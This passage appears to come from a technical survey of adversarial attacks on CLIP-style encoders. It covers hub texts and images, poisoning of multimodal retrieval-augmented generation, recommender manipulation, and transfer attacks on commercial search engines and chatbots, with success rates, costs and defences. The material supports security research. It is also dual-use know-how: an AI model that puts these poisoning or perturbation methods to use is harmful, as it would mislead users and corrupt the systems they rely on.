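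They then looked for a text whose embedding lies near that centre. A language model trained to reconstruct captions from their embeddings generated 4,096 texts, and the researchers kept the best. A search program then replaced one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping several of the best versions. For one CLIP model, this took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors and produced 23 tokens of nonsense beginning "today color photo". The method uses only texts, images and their embeddings, so the attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights.

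Deguchi and colleagues added the text to collections of captions and searched them with images. The table gives the share of images for which a correct caption ranked first.

| Encoder | MS-COCO: before | MS-COCO: one hub text | Flickr30k: before | Flickr30k: one hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 57.0% | 52.4% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
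| LAION CLIP, ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Apple DFN5B, ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | 70.4% | 41.1% | 92.2% | 63.4% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 85.5% | 69.6% |

The encoder with the best results on the clean collections lost the most, so high accuracy on clean data does not protect an encoder. Inserting 1,000 copies lowered the accuracy of the top result almost no further, but the copies filled much of the rest of the list. With Apple's encoder, the share of correct MS-COCO captions among the first 1,000 results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%. In a comparison with ViT-B/32, 1,000 copies of a randomly chosen caption did almost no damage. Removing exact duplicates would be an obvious countermeasure, though an attacker could vary the copies.

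The same hub text also undermines CLIPScore as a measure of caption quality. CLIPScore is the similarity between the image and caption embeddings, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. Deguchi and colleagues gave every image the hub text as its caption and compared its scores with those of human-written captions. On MS-COCO, the hub text had the higher average with all ten encoders. With ViT-B/32, it averaged 0.842 against 0.759 for the human captions and scored higher in 78.6% of individual comparisons.

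On nocaps, a collection with many objects that MS-COCO lacks, the hub text had the higher average with only five of the ten encoders. With Apple's encoder, its share of wins fell from 90.0% to 41.1%. The hub text, like the image hubs, works best on the kind of data used to make it. The same researchers had earlier found a comparable text for machine translation in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics* (2026), where one fixed text scored higher on an automatic quality measure than the translations that a real model produced for each sentence.

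People would recognise the hub text as nonsense, and a language model could probably filter it out. Deguchi and colleagues recommend such filters, but warn that checking every item takes a lot of computation and that a strict filter may reject texts full of technical terms or new words.

### Altered items and altered queries

The attacks described so far add an item to the collection, but an attacker can change the query instead. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), for instance, perturbs only the image that a user submits, so that the search returns irrelevant material from an untouched database. For typed queries, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* attributes the weakness partly to training, which can succeed even if the encoder ignores word order. A later section gives the recall of different encoders under misspelt queries.

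An altered query affects only one search, but it shifts the query embedding, which changes the score of every item and can push the right one far down the list. A hub takes only one place in the list. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should report results for the first five and ten places as well as the first. An attack that moves the right image from first to second place has little effect on a user who looks at a page of results.

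Operators can screen items much more thoroughly than queries. An uploaded item stays in the collection, so the operator can test it against thousands of past queries before publishing it, repeat the test later and delete the item if necessary. A query arrives once and needs an answer within a fraction of a second, so the operator has time to correct the spelling of a text query or recompress an image query, but little more.

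Screening by frequency also misses items made for a single query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes an attack that adds a few tokens to a text so that it matches one chosen query. With five added tokens, the altered caption ranked first among 25,000 MS-COCO captions for its query image every time. Such a caption might never come up for any other query, in which case a hub detector would not flag it.

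### Reranking, recommendation and product search

Many search engines use embeddings only to select candidates, then rerank them with a slower model. This can be a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the item together instead of embedding them separately. The available attacks on such systems target text search. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), malicious documents reached the top ten results for 73.2% of queries despite a cross-encoder, and for 79.4% when the attack used the cross-encoder's scores. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its altered documents transfer between cross-encoders, embedding-based rankers and language models.

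These documents contain words that any ranker can process. An image hub depends on a perturbation made for one encoder, so a reranker with a different image encoder might lower its rank. Hubs transferred poorly between unrelated encoders, which supports this guess, but an attacker could also optimize the perturbation against the reranker.

Product search also uses signals unrelated to embeddings. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes an image search service in the Taobao shopping app, where a fine-tuned model orders candidate products by the predicted probability of a click. A hub would also need a high predicted click probability to rank well. New items have no click history, however, so systems have to rank them largely by their content.

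Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, studied this situation for new videos in a recommender, using CLIP and a related encoder, SigLIP. With SigLIP, a white-box perturbation of the pixels put the video among the top 500 recommendations for 91.5% of users in a target group. This fell to 0.6% after simulated platform processing, which compresses, rescales and sometimes crops uploads. A perturbation built to survive the processing might do better, as the hubs adapted to image transformations did.

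Visible edits survived, and adding captions, stickers and hashtags raised the share from 1.5% to 15.2% and moved a video up by 32 percentage points in the ranking. The same search with random words gained 25.7 points, so most of the benefit did not come from matching the target group's interests. Wang and colleagues found that ranking new videos by their frames alone, with the text masked, removed this gain and also improved recommendations of new videos. Their final system strictly limits the influence of the cover and title, which provides a guarantee against any edit to them.

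Adversarial training was a less attractive solution. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) proposes training recommenders on perturbed image and text embeddings. When Wang and colleagues applied this method to the SigLIP system, it cut the attacker's gain from 29.2 to 16.5 points but lowered ranking quality by 13%. The attacks tested in *Band Together* perturb the embeddings directly, so their results do not show that a merchant could find a photograph with the same effect.

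In other work, the shopper is an AI agent rather than a human. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), the attacker combines a perturbed product image with a rewritten description. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) assumes a merchant who controls only their own product image but knows how the page will look to the agent. The paper presents this as a benchmark setting, not as a claim about live shops.

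### From test collections to real search engines

Zhang and colleagues' largest image collection held 5,000 items, and commercial collections can be many thousands of times larger. To rank first, a hub must be more similar to the query than every other image in the collection. The hub's average similarity of 0.392 is enough when the right image scores 0.311, but a billion images may include several closer matches. The hub's advantage could therefore shrink as the collection grows. Inserting the same hub into nested samples of 5,000, 500,000 and 50 million images would measure this directly.

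Large engines also use approximate indexes, which compare a query with only part of the collection. One common type divides the embeddings into regions and searches the few nearest the query. A search that skips a hub's region would miss the hub. But the hub's embedding lies unusually close to text queries, so many searches might include its region. This type of index could therefore make the hub appear in results more or less often, and the effect may differ for other types.

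The queries in these experiments are mostly full sentences describing photographs. But people often type just two or three words, a brand name or a product number, and a few popular queries can account for much of the traffic. Some engines also match keywords, and Habler and colleagues note that an item optimised for embedding similarity may not rank well in them. A realistic test would draw queries from a search log, weight them by frequency, and count how often the hub appears in the results that users see.

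## Experiments on systems that retrieve images and then generate an answer

Someone who searches for a photograph can see when a result is irrelevant. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model processes the results and writes an answer, and the user may see only that answer. Such a system has three parts. The collection holds photographs, captioned images or screenshots of document pages. The retriever works like an image search engine and picks the k items whose embeddings are most similar to that of the question q. The generator, a language model that accepts images, receives the question and these items and writes the answer a:

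$$Z=\underset{I\in D}{\text{top-}k}\;\cos\big(\theta(q),\theta(I)\big),\qquad a=G(q,Z)$$

Here D is the collection, θ the encoder and G the generator. The generator receives the retrieved items themselves, not their embeddings, and usually processes images with its own vision encoder. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, BindDiffusion and PandaGPT worked directly from the embedding that the attacker had altered. In a retrieval system, the encoder's errors affect only which items reach the generator.

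An attack on the collection has to meet two conditions. The retriever must return the planted item for the questions the attacker is targeting, and the generator must then give the attacker's answer. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) takes these conditions from earlier work on text-only systems. An adversarial hub in image search has to meet only the first condition.

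### What the attackers change

Shereen and colleagues attack systems that answer questions from screenshots of document pages. Their attacker adds a single page to a collection of 1,000. The researchers start from a page that is irrelevant to all the test questions and perturb it by up to 8/255 to minimise

$$L=\lambda_R L_R+\lambda_G L_G$$

The retrieval loss L_R falls as the page becomes more similar to the targeted questions and less similar to the others. The generation loss L_G falls as the generator becomes more likely to give the attacker's answer to the targeted questions and the right answer to the others. The weights λ balance the two losses. In the targeted version, the attacker wants a false answer to one or a few questions. In the universal version, the attacker wants the system to retrieve the page for every question and reply "I will not reply to you!", making the system useless.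 The main experiments assume the attacker has the model weights of both the encoder and the generator.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on systems that answer questions consisting of a photograph and text. The systems retrieve from collections of image-text pairs, with 481,782 pairs from the dataset InfoSeek and 335,135 from OVEN. For each of 50 questions per dataset, the attacker plants five pairs whose text repeats the question and then supports a false answer. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the image. The attacker can copy the user's own photograph, which requires no access to any model but leaves an image that doesn't match the false text. Alternatively, the attacker can generate an image that matches the text and perturb it by up to 32/255 so that the encoder places the pair close to the question.

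Luo and colleagues perturb the user's photograph instead of the collection, aiming to make the answer worse without choosing a particular false answer. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026), the attacker changes no pixels. A language model writes several false captions for an existing image, and a program picks the caption closest to the question from those similar enough to the image.

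The table gives one or more typical results from each study.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Encoder and generator | Retrieval | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues, one question | One page image | CLIP, SmolVLM | Planted page first in all 5 runs | Similarity to attacker's answer: 0.98 |
| Shereen and colleagues, every question | One page image | CLIP, SmolVLM | Planted page first for 90% | Similarity: 0.93 |
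| Shereen and colleagues, every question | One page image | GME, SmolVLM | Planted page first for 0% | Similarity: 0.00 |
| Liu and colleagues, perturbed pictures | Five image-text pairs | Fine-tuned CLIP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% of retrieved items | Attacker's answer: 94% |
| Liu and colleagues, copied photographs | Five image-text pairs | Fine-tuned CLIP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% of retrieved items | Attacker's answer: 98% |
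| Luo and colleagues | The user's photograph | Fine-tuned CLIP, BLIP-2 | Recall@5 falls from 74.6% to 31.8% | Answer score falls from 41.3 to 28.8 |
| Edemacu and Shokri | One caption | OpenCLIP, BLIP-2 | Planted caption in first two for 94% | Attacker's answer: 67% |

The last two columns mix several measures. Shereen and colleagues use a text encoder to measure how similar the generated answer is to the attacker's answer, instead of reporting the share of successful attacks. For most of their tables, they also place the planted page directly in the generator's input, so those scores don't measure retrieval. One figure from their tests with retrieval looks wrong. The universal attack scores 0.98 with the encoder ColPali, although in their main results ColPali never ranked the planted page first.

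The retrieval figure that Liu and colleagues report is evidently the share of the three retrieved items that are planted pairs, since it drops to exactly 0.33 when only one planted pair is left. Edemacu and Shokri count an attack as successful if the generator's answer appears in the planted caption, whether or not the retriever returned that caption. With SigLIP on the WebQA dataset, they report a success rate of 25%, although the retriever returned the caption for only 11% of questions, so some of the successes are probably coincidences.

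Most of these attackers also know the question in advance. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that this is true of most multimodal attacks and studies unknown questions instead. Part of its method is to aim a planted item at the centre of a cluster of questions, much as concept hubs do. Of the attacks on collections in the table, only the universal page had to work on new questions that were not just rewordings of the old ones.

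### CLIP and newer document encoders

Shereen and colleagues compared CLIP with ColPali and GME, two encoders trained to retrieve documents. The ranges cover three generators because the attack optimises the page for the encoder and the generator together.

| Encoder | Right page first, no attack | Planted page first: one question | Planted page first: five related questions | Planted page first: every question |
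|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

The universal attack failed against the newer encoders at the retrieval stage. The attacker's page appeared among the first five results for at most 19% of questions with GME and 6% with ColPali. When the researchers put the page into the generator's input themselves, the generators paired with GME gave the attacker's reply almost word for word.

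Shereen and colleagues suggest that the gap between image and text embeddings explains the difference. In a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embedding space, the questions form a separate cluster, so a single image can be close to all of them. ColPali and GME mix questions with pages, and no single point is close to every question.

ColPali also scores pages differently. It keeps one vector $q_i$ for each token of the question and many vectors $p_j$ for the page, and adds up the best match for each token:

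$$S(q,p)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot p_j$$

When the researchers replaced the maximum with an average, the planted page ranked first for 25% of questions instead of none. But GME also resisted the universal attack, and it uses a single vector per page, so scoring by the maximum cannot fully explain the resistance. CLIP may also have been easier to attack because it performs poorly on documents. Before the attack, it ranked the right page first for only 21% of questions, so the planted page often had weak competitors.

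The newer encoders are much less robust against targeted attacks. The table's figures for one question come from only five runs per combination, each with a different starting page. On a second dataset, of company sustainability reports, all three encoders ranked the planted page first in every targeted run. The universal attack again worked far better on CLIP (71–73%) than on ColPali (4–5%) or GME (0%).

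Weak retrieval may also explain the highest attack success rate in Edemacu and Shokri, 91.6%, which comes from using SigLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator on the MultimodalQA dataset. Before the attack, SigLIP ranked the right image first for only 15% of those questions, while CLIP did so for 97%. With CLIP and the same generator, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. But weak retrieval doesn't always make the attack easier. SigLIP did about as badly on WebQA before the attack, yet it rarely returned the planted captions there.

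### Retrieved items that leave the answer unchanged

The generation condition fails most clearly when an attack is prepared on the right encoder but the wrong generator. In Shereen and colleagues' targeted test, such pages ranked first in 76% of cases, but the answers had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the attacker's answer. Attacks prepared on the wrong encoder and the wrong generator scored 0.46, so the pages made for the right encoder had no measurable effect on the answer even though the retriever returned them. (The similarity is not zero because a true and a false answer to the same question have much in common.) The part of the perturbation that controls the answer works only on the generator it was made for.

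Images made without access to the retriever or the generator show the same split between success at retrieval and success at generation. Shereen and colleagues asked two commercial models to draw an image that the retriever would return for a given question and that would make the generator give a chosen answer. With CLIP and GME, the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash always ranked first, but the answers scored only 0.41 to 0.55. Images from GPT-5 ranked first in 40% of cases and scored 0.63 to 0.87 when placed in the generator's input. The researchers attribute the partial success of these attacks to readable text in the images, which both the encoder and the generator can process.

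Liu and colleagues tested an attack on the encoder alone as one of five baselines. The attack perturbs only the planted picture, until its CLIP embedding is close to that of the user's photograph. The accompanying text supports the false answer but does not repeat the question. This comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator.

| Attack | InfoSeek: retrieved places | InfoSeek: attacker's answer | OVEN: retrieved places | OVEN: attacker's answer |
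|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pairs without perturbation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Text-only attack (PoisonedRAG) with generated pictures | 5% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Picture perturbed against CLIP only | 19% | 18% | 63% | 32% |
| Full attack, perturbed pictures | 97% | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| Full attack, copied photographs | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

On InfoSeek, the CLIP-only attack mostly failed at retrieval. On OVEN, its planted pairs made up nearly two thirds of the retrieved pairs, but the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 32% of questions and the correct answer to 54%. The number of planted pairs retrieved cannot explain the low success rate, because in a defence test that left only one copied-photograph pair among the three retrieved, the generator still gave the attacker's answer to 78% of OVEN questions.

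This is probably because the perturbed picture resembles the user's photograph only to the encoder. The generator receives a picture of something else, next to a genuine pair that matches the question. The perturbed-picture attack also lost much of its effect when the system retrieved more items than the attacker had planted. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the generator could tell the planted pictures from the genuine ones. Most of the full attack's advantage on OVEN seems to come from the text. Without the repeated question, the attack's perturbed-picture version took 71% of the places but produced the attacker's answer for only 36% of questions.

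An attack on the user's photograph can also ruin retrieval without ruining the answer. Luo and colleagues use two perturbations, each limited to 8/255. The one added to the retriever's copy of the photograph moves its embedding away from its own caption and question and towards a passage about an unrelated image. The one added to the generator's copy is the universal perturbation from *X-Transfer Attacks*. The study also tests the universal perturbation in both copies, so comparing the two attacks isolates the effect of the worse retrieval. Recall@5 here is the share of questions for which at least one of five retrieved items contains a correct answer.

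| Perturbation | OK-VQA, fine-tuned CLIP: Recall@5 | OK-VQA: BLIP-2 answer score | InfoSeek, SigLIP: Recall@5 | InfoSeek: BLIP-2 exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 41.3 | 44.5% | 21.6% |
| Universal, both copies | 72.7% | 35.5 | 24.4% | 11.8% |
| Retrieval attack and universal | 31.8% | 28.8 | 4.4% | 5.5% |

On OK-VQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, the retrieval attack lowered recall by 41 percentage points but BLIP-2's answer score by only 7. BLIP-2 could presumably answer many of these questions from the photograph and what it had learned in training. LLaVA's score, which was much higher before the attack, fell by just 3 points. On InfoSeek, whose questions require more specialised facts, BLIP-2's share of exact answers fell by more than half.

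The combined attack requires the retriever and the generator to receive different copies of the photograph. Users normally upload one file, so an attacker who controls only that file would need a single perturbation that misleads both models.

False captions had a different effect on WebQA. OpenCLIP returned the planted caption among its two results for 94% of questions, but BLIP-2 gave the attacker's answer to only 67% and LLaVA to 55%. The caption still lowered the share of correct answers from 34.5% to 4.5% with BLIP-2 and from 39.4% to 6.3% with LLaVA, even though the right image was among the two results for 65% of questions. Many of the answers that didn't match the attacker's were therefore wrong in some other way, and the strict matching rule may have missed answers that paraphrased the caption. An attacker who only wants the system to fail would count any wrong answer as a success.

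### Edited pictures

In *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker edits a relevant picture so that it shows a false fact, without the perturbations or attacker-controlled text that most of these attacks depend on. The paper notes that many systems generate their own captions and use them only for retrieval, so a false caption would never reach the generator. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, for example, the attacker could edit the foot. The picture would still be recognisable as a rooster, and an automatic caption would probably not mention the toes. The generator examines the foot only when answering a question about it.

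The researchers planted 1,260 such pictures, one for each question, in collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. They tested six recent models as generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and passed only the top search result to the generator. With the largest collections, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 40% and 65% of questions, depending on the models and the collection. This is an end-to-end rate, since the retriever had to return the picture and the generator had to give the false answer. In a separate measurement, on questions a model could answer correctly without retrieval, the edited picture changed its answer in more than 60% of cases on average.

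Newer encoders offered no protection. Among 30,000 MS-COCO photographs, CLIP ranked the edited picture first for 67% of questions, SigLIP for 77% and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B for 84%. The picture really is relevant to the question, so a better encoder is more likely to find it. CLIP's figure was higher, at 89%, when the collection had only 1,000 photographs.

These results may overstate the success rate in practice. They exclude the 27% of attempts in which the edit failed an automatic check, and the model that checked the edits also judged the answers. The other photographs in the collection came from MS-COCO or Flickr30k and had no special connection to the questions. A real collection might contain several genuine pictures of roosters that compete with the false one.

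### Defences

Three of the studies tested a simple defence, rephrasing the question before retrieval, and it did little. In Edemacu and Shokri's test with OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 67% to 63%. In Shereen and colleagues' targeted test, CLIP still ranked the planted page first every time. They write that the answers did not change either, but their tables show lower similarity to the attacker's answer, for example 0.59 instead of 1.00 with the generator InternVL3. Rephrasing may therefore protect the answer somewhat even when it does not protect retrieval.

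Liu and colleagues tested the widest range of defences. The table gives the share of InfoSeek questions that received the attacker's answer. The last four rows come from a smaller test of 20 questions.

| Defence | Perturbed pictures | Copied photographs | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Rephrase the question | 74% | 95% | not given |
| Remove duplicate images | 94% | 54% | not given |
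| None (20 questions) | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Retrieve by image only | 60% | 85% | 35% |
| Retrieve by text only | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Retrieve by each separately and merge | 65% | 85% | 60% |

Removing duplicates weakens the copied-photograph attack because its five planted pairs contain the same image. The duplicate check compared exact file fingerprints, so slightly different copies would probably escape removal. Changing how the system retrieves also lowered the success rates, but it made the system much worse for honest users.

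Cleaning the images with a diffusion model lowered the success rate of attacks that used perturbed pictures on OVEN by 66 points. It lowered the rate by only 4 points for attacks that used copied photographs, which need no perturbation. It also reduced accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%, and cleaning the whole collection took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs. Image cleaning cannot help against false captions and would be unlikely to remove a deliberate edit such as an extra toe.

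False captions are hard to detect by measuring how well they match their images. Edemacu and Shokri compared the image-caption similarity of true and false captions, and the two distributions largely overlapped. Their attack selects false captions that are similar to their images. An encoder that measures the overall match between an image and a sentence is also bad at detecting one wrong detail in the sentence.

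Retrieving more items can weaken an attack that plants only one. When Shereen and colleagues increased the number of retrieved items from one to five, their targeted attack on CLIP and SmolVLM stopped working, and the similarity between the generated answer and the attacker's answer fell from 1.00 to −0.05. An adaptive attack, prepared for five retrieved items, raised the similarity to 0.57 on average, but it failed with the newer encoders ColPali and GME. Retrieving more items is less useful as a defence when the attacker can plant many. With ten planted pairs per question, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded almost every time at all the retrieval sizes they tried.

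Shereen and colleagues also used a second vision-language model to judge whether the retrieved page was relevant and whether the answer was relevant and agreed with the page. Two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, approved no more than 3% of attacked cases on average. When the attacker optimised the page against the judge as well, approval rose to between 79% and 100%. The researchers conclude that a judge does not make the system more robust, but pages optimised against other judges still failed with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, so a judge that the attacker cannot identify might help. The test covers only attacked cases, so it does not show whether the judges also reject many good answers, which would make them of little use.

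A more promising idea is to generate a separate answer from each retrieved item and keep the majority answer. Shereen and colleagues expect that this vote would easily detect their attack, which plants only one page, but they did not test it. Voting would slow the system down, and it would not help when an attacker's items make up most of those retrieved, as the five planted pairs did in *Poisoned-MRAG*.

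## Attacks on commercial services whose encoder is unknown

Most attackers in the experiments so far had the encoder's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has only a website or a paid API, and the company may not disclose which encoder it uses. The attacker must then rely on surrogate encoders, repeated queries or both.

### Surrogates and shared ancestry

Zhang and colleagues tested surrogates with their illusions, images perturbed until their embeddings are close to a text the attacker chose. With K surrogates θ₁ to θ_K, the attacker minimises the average distance to the target text y:

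$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\theta_k(x+\delta),\,\theta_k(y)\big)\Big]$$

The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table shows how often a classifier using each encoder gave the altered images the attacker's label.

| Prepared on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
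| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

CLIP's image encoder comes in two designs. A ResNet applies small filters across the image, while a vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates them through attention. ImageBind builds on a transformer CLIP and AudioCLIP on a ResNet one. Illusions made on a single encoder worked only on models in the same family, transformer or ResNet. The 1% for AudioCLIP is no better than chance, since AudioCLIP also gave 1% of unaltered images the target label.

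An attacker who doesn't know the encoder's design can prepare the image on both surrogates, as in the last row. But each of the four encoders in the table is either one of those surrogates or closely related to one, so this result does not show that such an image would fool an encoder from a third family.

Further training can also stop attacks from transferring. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version that is still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version. A company that fine-tunes a public CLIP on its own data might gain similar protection by accident, although one model is weak evidence for that.

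How well an attack transfers also depends on how much the attacker wants to achieve. An illusion only has to beat the other labels for one image, whereas a hub has to beat thousands of images for many queries. Hubs that Zhang and colleagues prepared on other encoders almost never ranked first in a search with AudioCLIP, even though the OpenCLIP ResNet was one of those encoders.

An attacker who only wants the system to fail has an easier task. *Transform to Transfer* describes an attack that changes pixel values by up to 8/255 and replaces one word per caption. When prepared on a transformer CLIP and tested on a ResNet CLIP that used Flickr30k images to search for captions, it succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 13% for a basic gradient attack. Attacks can therefore transfer between the two designs, although this one only has to keep the correct caption from ranking first.

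### Querying the service

The other route needs no surrogate. Zhang and colleagues used the Square attack, which makes random changes to square regions of the image, queries the encoder after each one and keeps the change if the score improves. Let s_t be the similarity to the target text and s_j the similarity to each other label. The attack minimises

$$-s_t+\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

which moves the image towards the target and away from the other labels. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but that would contradict its own description.) On average, the attack took 18,942 queries per image against ImageBind. Against AudioCLIP it took only 4,112 and fooled the classifier on every image.

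Zhang and colleagues then attacked Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service. When they used only queries, the classifier assigned 30% of images to the target label, after an average of 20,919 queries. Illusions made on surrogate models, without any queries, succeeded in 3% of cases. Starting the query attack from these illusions raised the success rate to 42% and reduced the average to 18,019 queries.

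At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per image, the combined attack cost about $108 per 100 images, compared with about $126 for queries alone. Google's embedding service cost $0.0025 per image, according to the same paper, so the combined attack would have cost about $4,500 there with the same number of queries.

The Titan figures are rough because the test used only 50 images. The rates of 30% and 42% correspond to 15 and 21 images, a difference that could be due to chance. The 3% rate cannot come from 50 images, because each image counts for 2%, so it may refer to a different sample. The paper does not give Titan's version or the date of the test.

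The researchers also built the classifier themselves, so they tested the embedding service and not a finished product that uses it. With an embedding service, the attacker can measure after every query how close the image is to the target. A product that returns only a label or a list of results reveals much less. The attacked images reached an average similarity of 0.42 to their targets, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs. That similarity can be enough to fool a classifier, but a generator would probably need a higher one, as the experiments with ImageBind showed.

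A surrogate model can also help when the attacker sees only labels. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) combined a perturbation prepared on CLIP with a query attack on an open ResNet-50 classifier, which reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. They note that providers often limit how many queries a user can make, so a reduction of this size could determine whether an attack is feasible.

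Hubs are harder to make with queries. In the hub study, Zhang and colleagues allowed 100,000 encoder queries per hub, which would cost only $6 at Titan's price. The hubs ranked first for 0.7% of search queries with ImageBind and 5.0% with the OpenCLIP ResNet. The 5.0% is low but far above the 0.1% for hubs transferred from surrogates, so querying the encoder helps most when no closely related encoder is available.

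### An image search application from Pinecone

The database company Pinecone publishes an example application that searches for images similar to a given one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the application uses a proprietary variant of CLIP. They prepared hubs using the OpenCLIP transformer and repeated their test with the 200 bird photographs.

In Pinecone's application, a hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and among the first five for 31.7%. By chance, an image would appear among the first five for about 2.5% of queries. When the search used the OpenCLIP transformer, an encoder the attacker had, the hub ranked first for 4.1% and among the first five for 61.0%. Not knowing Pinecone's encoder therefore roughly halved how often the hub appeared in the first five results but did not reduce how often it ranked first. One likely reason is that Pinecone's application was less accurate even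 before the attack. It ranked a correct photograph first for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the OpenCLIP transformer.

The hub reduced the correct results' share of first places by less than one percentage point. The test also used an application from a tutorial, so it does not measure what would happen in a customer's search engine with millions of images.

### Live search engines

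Xu and colleagues went further and submitted images to Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. They used one OpenCLIP transformer to find a single perturbation that they could add to any image. A perturbation tuned to the embeddings of particular images might not work on others, so they compared directions of change. If y₀ is the image's own label and y the target, the attack increases

$$\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta)-\theta(x),\;\theta(y)-\theta(y_0)\big)$$

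and lowers the same quantity for all other labels. At each step, the program also rotates, shifts and rescales the image and covers parts of it. This turned out to be essential. In tests on ImageNet classifiers, success was between 63% and 85% with these random changes and at most 12% without them.

To test the attack on live services, the researchers perturbed 100 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255, with "hen" as the target, and uploaded each one by hand as a search query. The attack succeeded for 53% of images on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu, counting results that resembled the target or belonged to a similar category. When only the target itself counted, the success rate was still above 40% on every service.

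Coincidence explains little of this result, because other attacks scored as low as 6% on Google. But the study used only one target for these services. The altered image was also the query, so the attacker changed the results of that search but did not plant an image in anyone else's results.

The same images also misled three chatbots, which the researchers asked to classify what they saw:

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
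|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen described as an artificial layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. If only the first row counted, GPT-4o's rate would be 16%.

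The same method, with a budget of 32/255, also misled ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have no connection to CLIP, in 70% of cases on average, so its success against these services does not show that they contain CLIP. GPT-4o's descriptions of an artificial layer suggest that the perturbation contains faint features of a hen, which many models can recognise whether or not they derive from CLIP.

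### Closed vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Even open chatbots differ in how close their image encoders are to CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA and OpenFlamingo as using a public CLIP encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have image encoders of their own. With closed models, an attacker has to guess which encoder is used, so most recent attacks use several surrogates.

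*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (March 2025) introduced M-Attack, which combines several surrogate models and matches local regions of the image to the target. The paper reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. But success varied greatly between models. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that, with three CLIP encoders as surrogates, M-Attack produced the chosen target on Claude 3.5 in only 7% of cases, while its own method did so in 26%.

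Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent tests, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They perturbed 1,000 photographs by up to 16/255, each to resemble a different MS-COCO picture. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B and the image-only encoder DINOv2.

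The IAU-FOA attack brings the embedding of the whole image closer to that of the target picture. It also sorts the image's patch vectors into ten groups and matches them with ten groups from the target picture, giving less weight to poor matches. It repeats this on copies with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder.

To score the attack, the researchers had each chatbot describe the altered image and the target picture in up to 25 words. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares IAU-FOA with two earlier attacks that used the same surrogates and budget. Jia and colleagues tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

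| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
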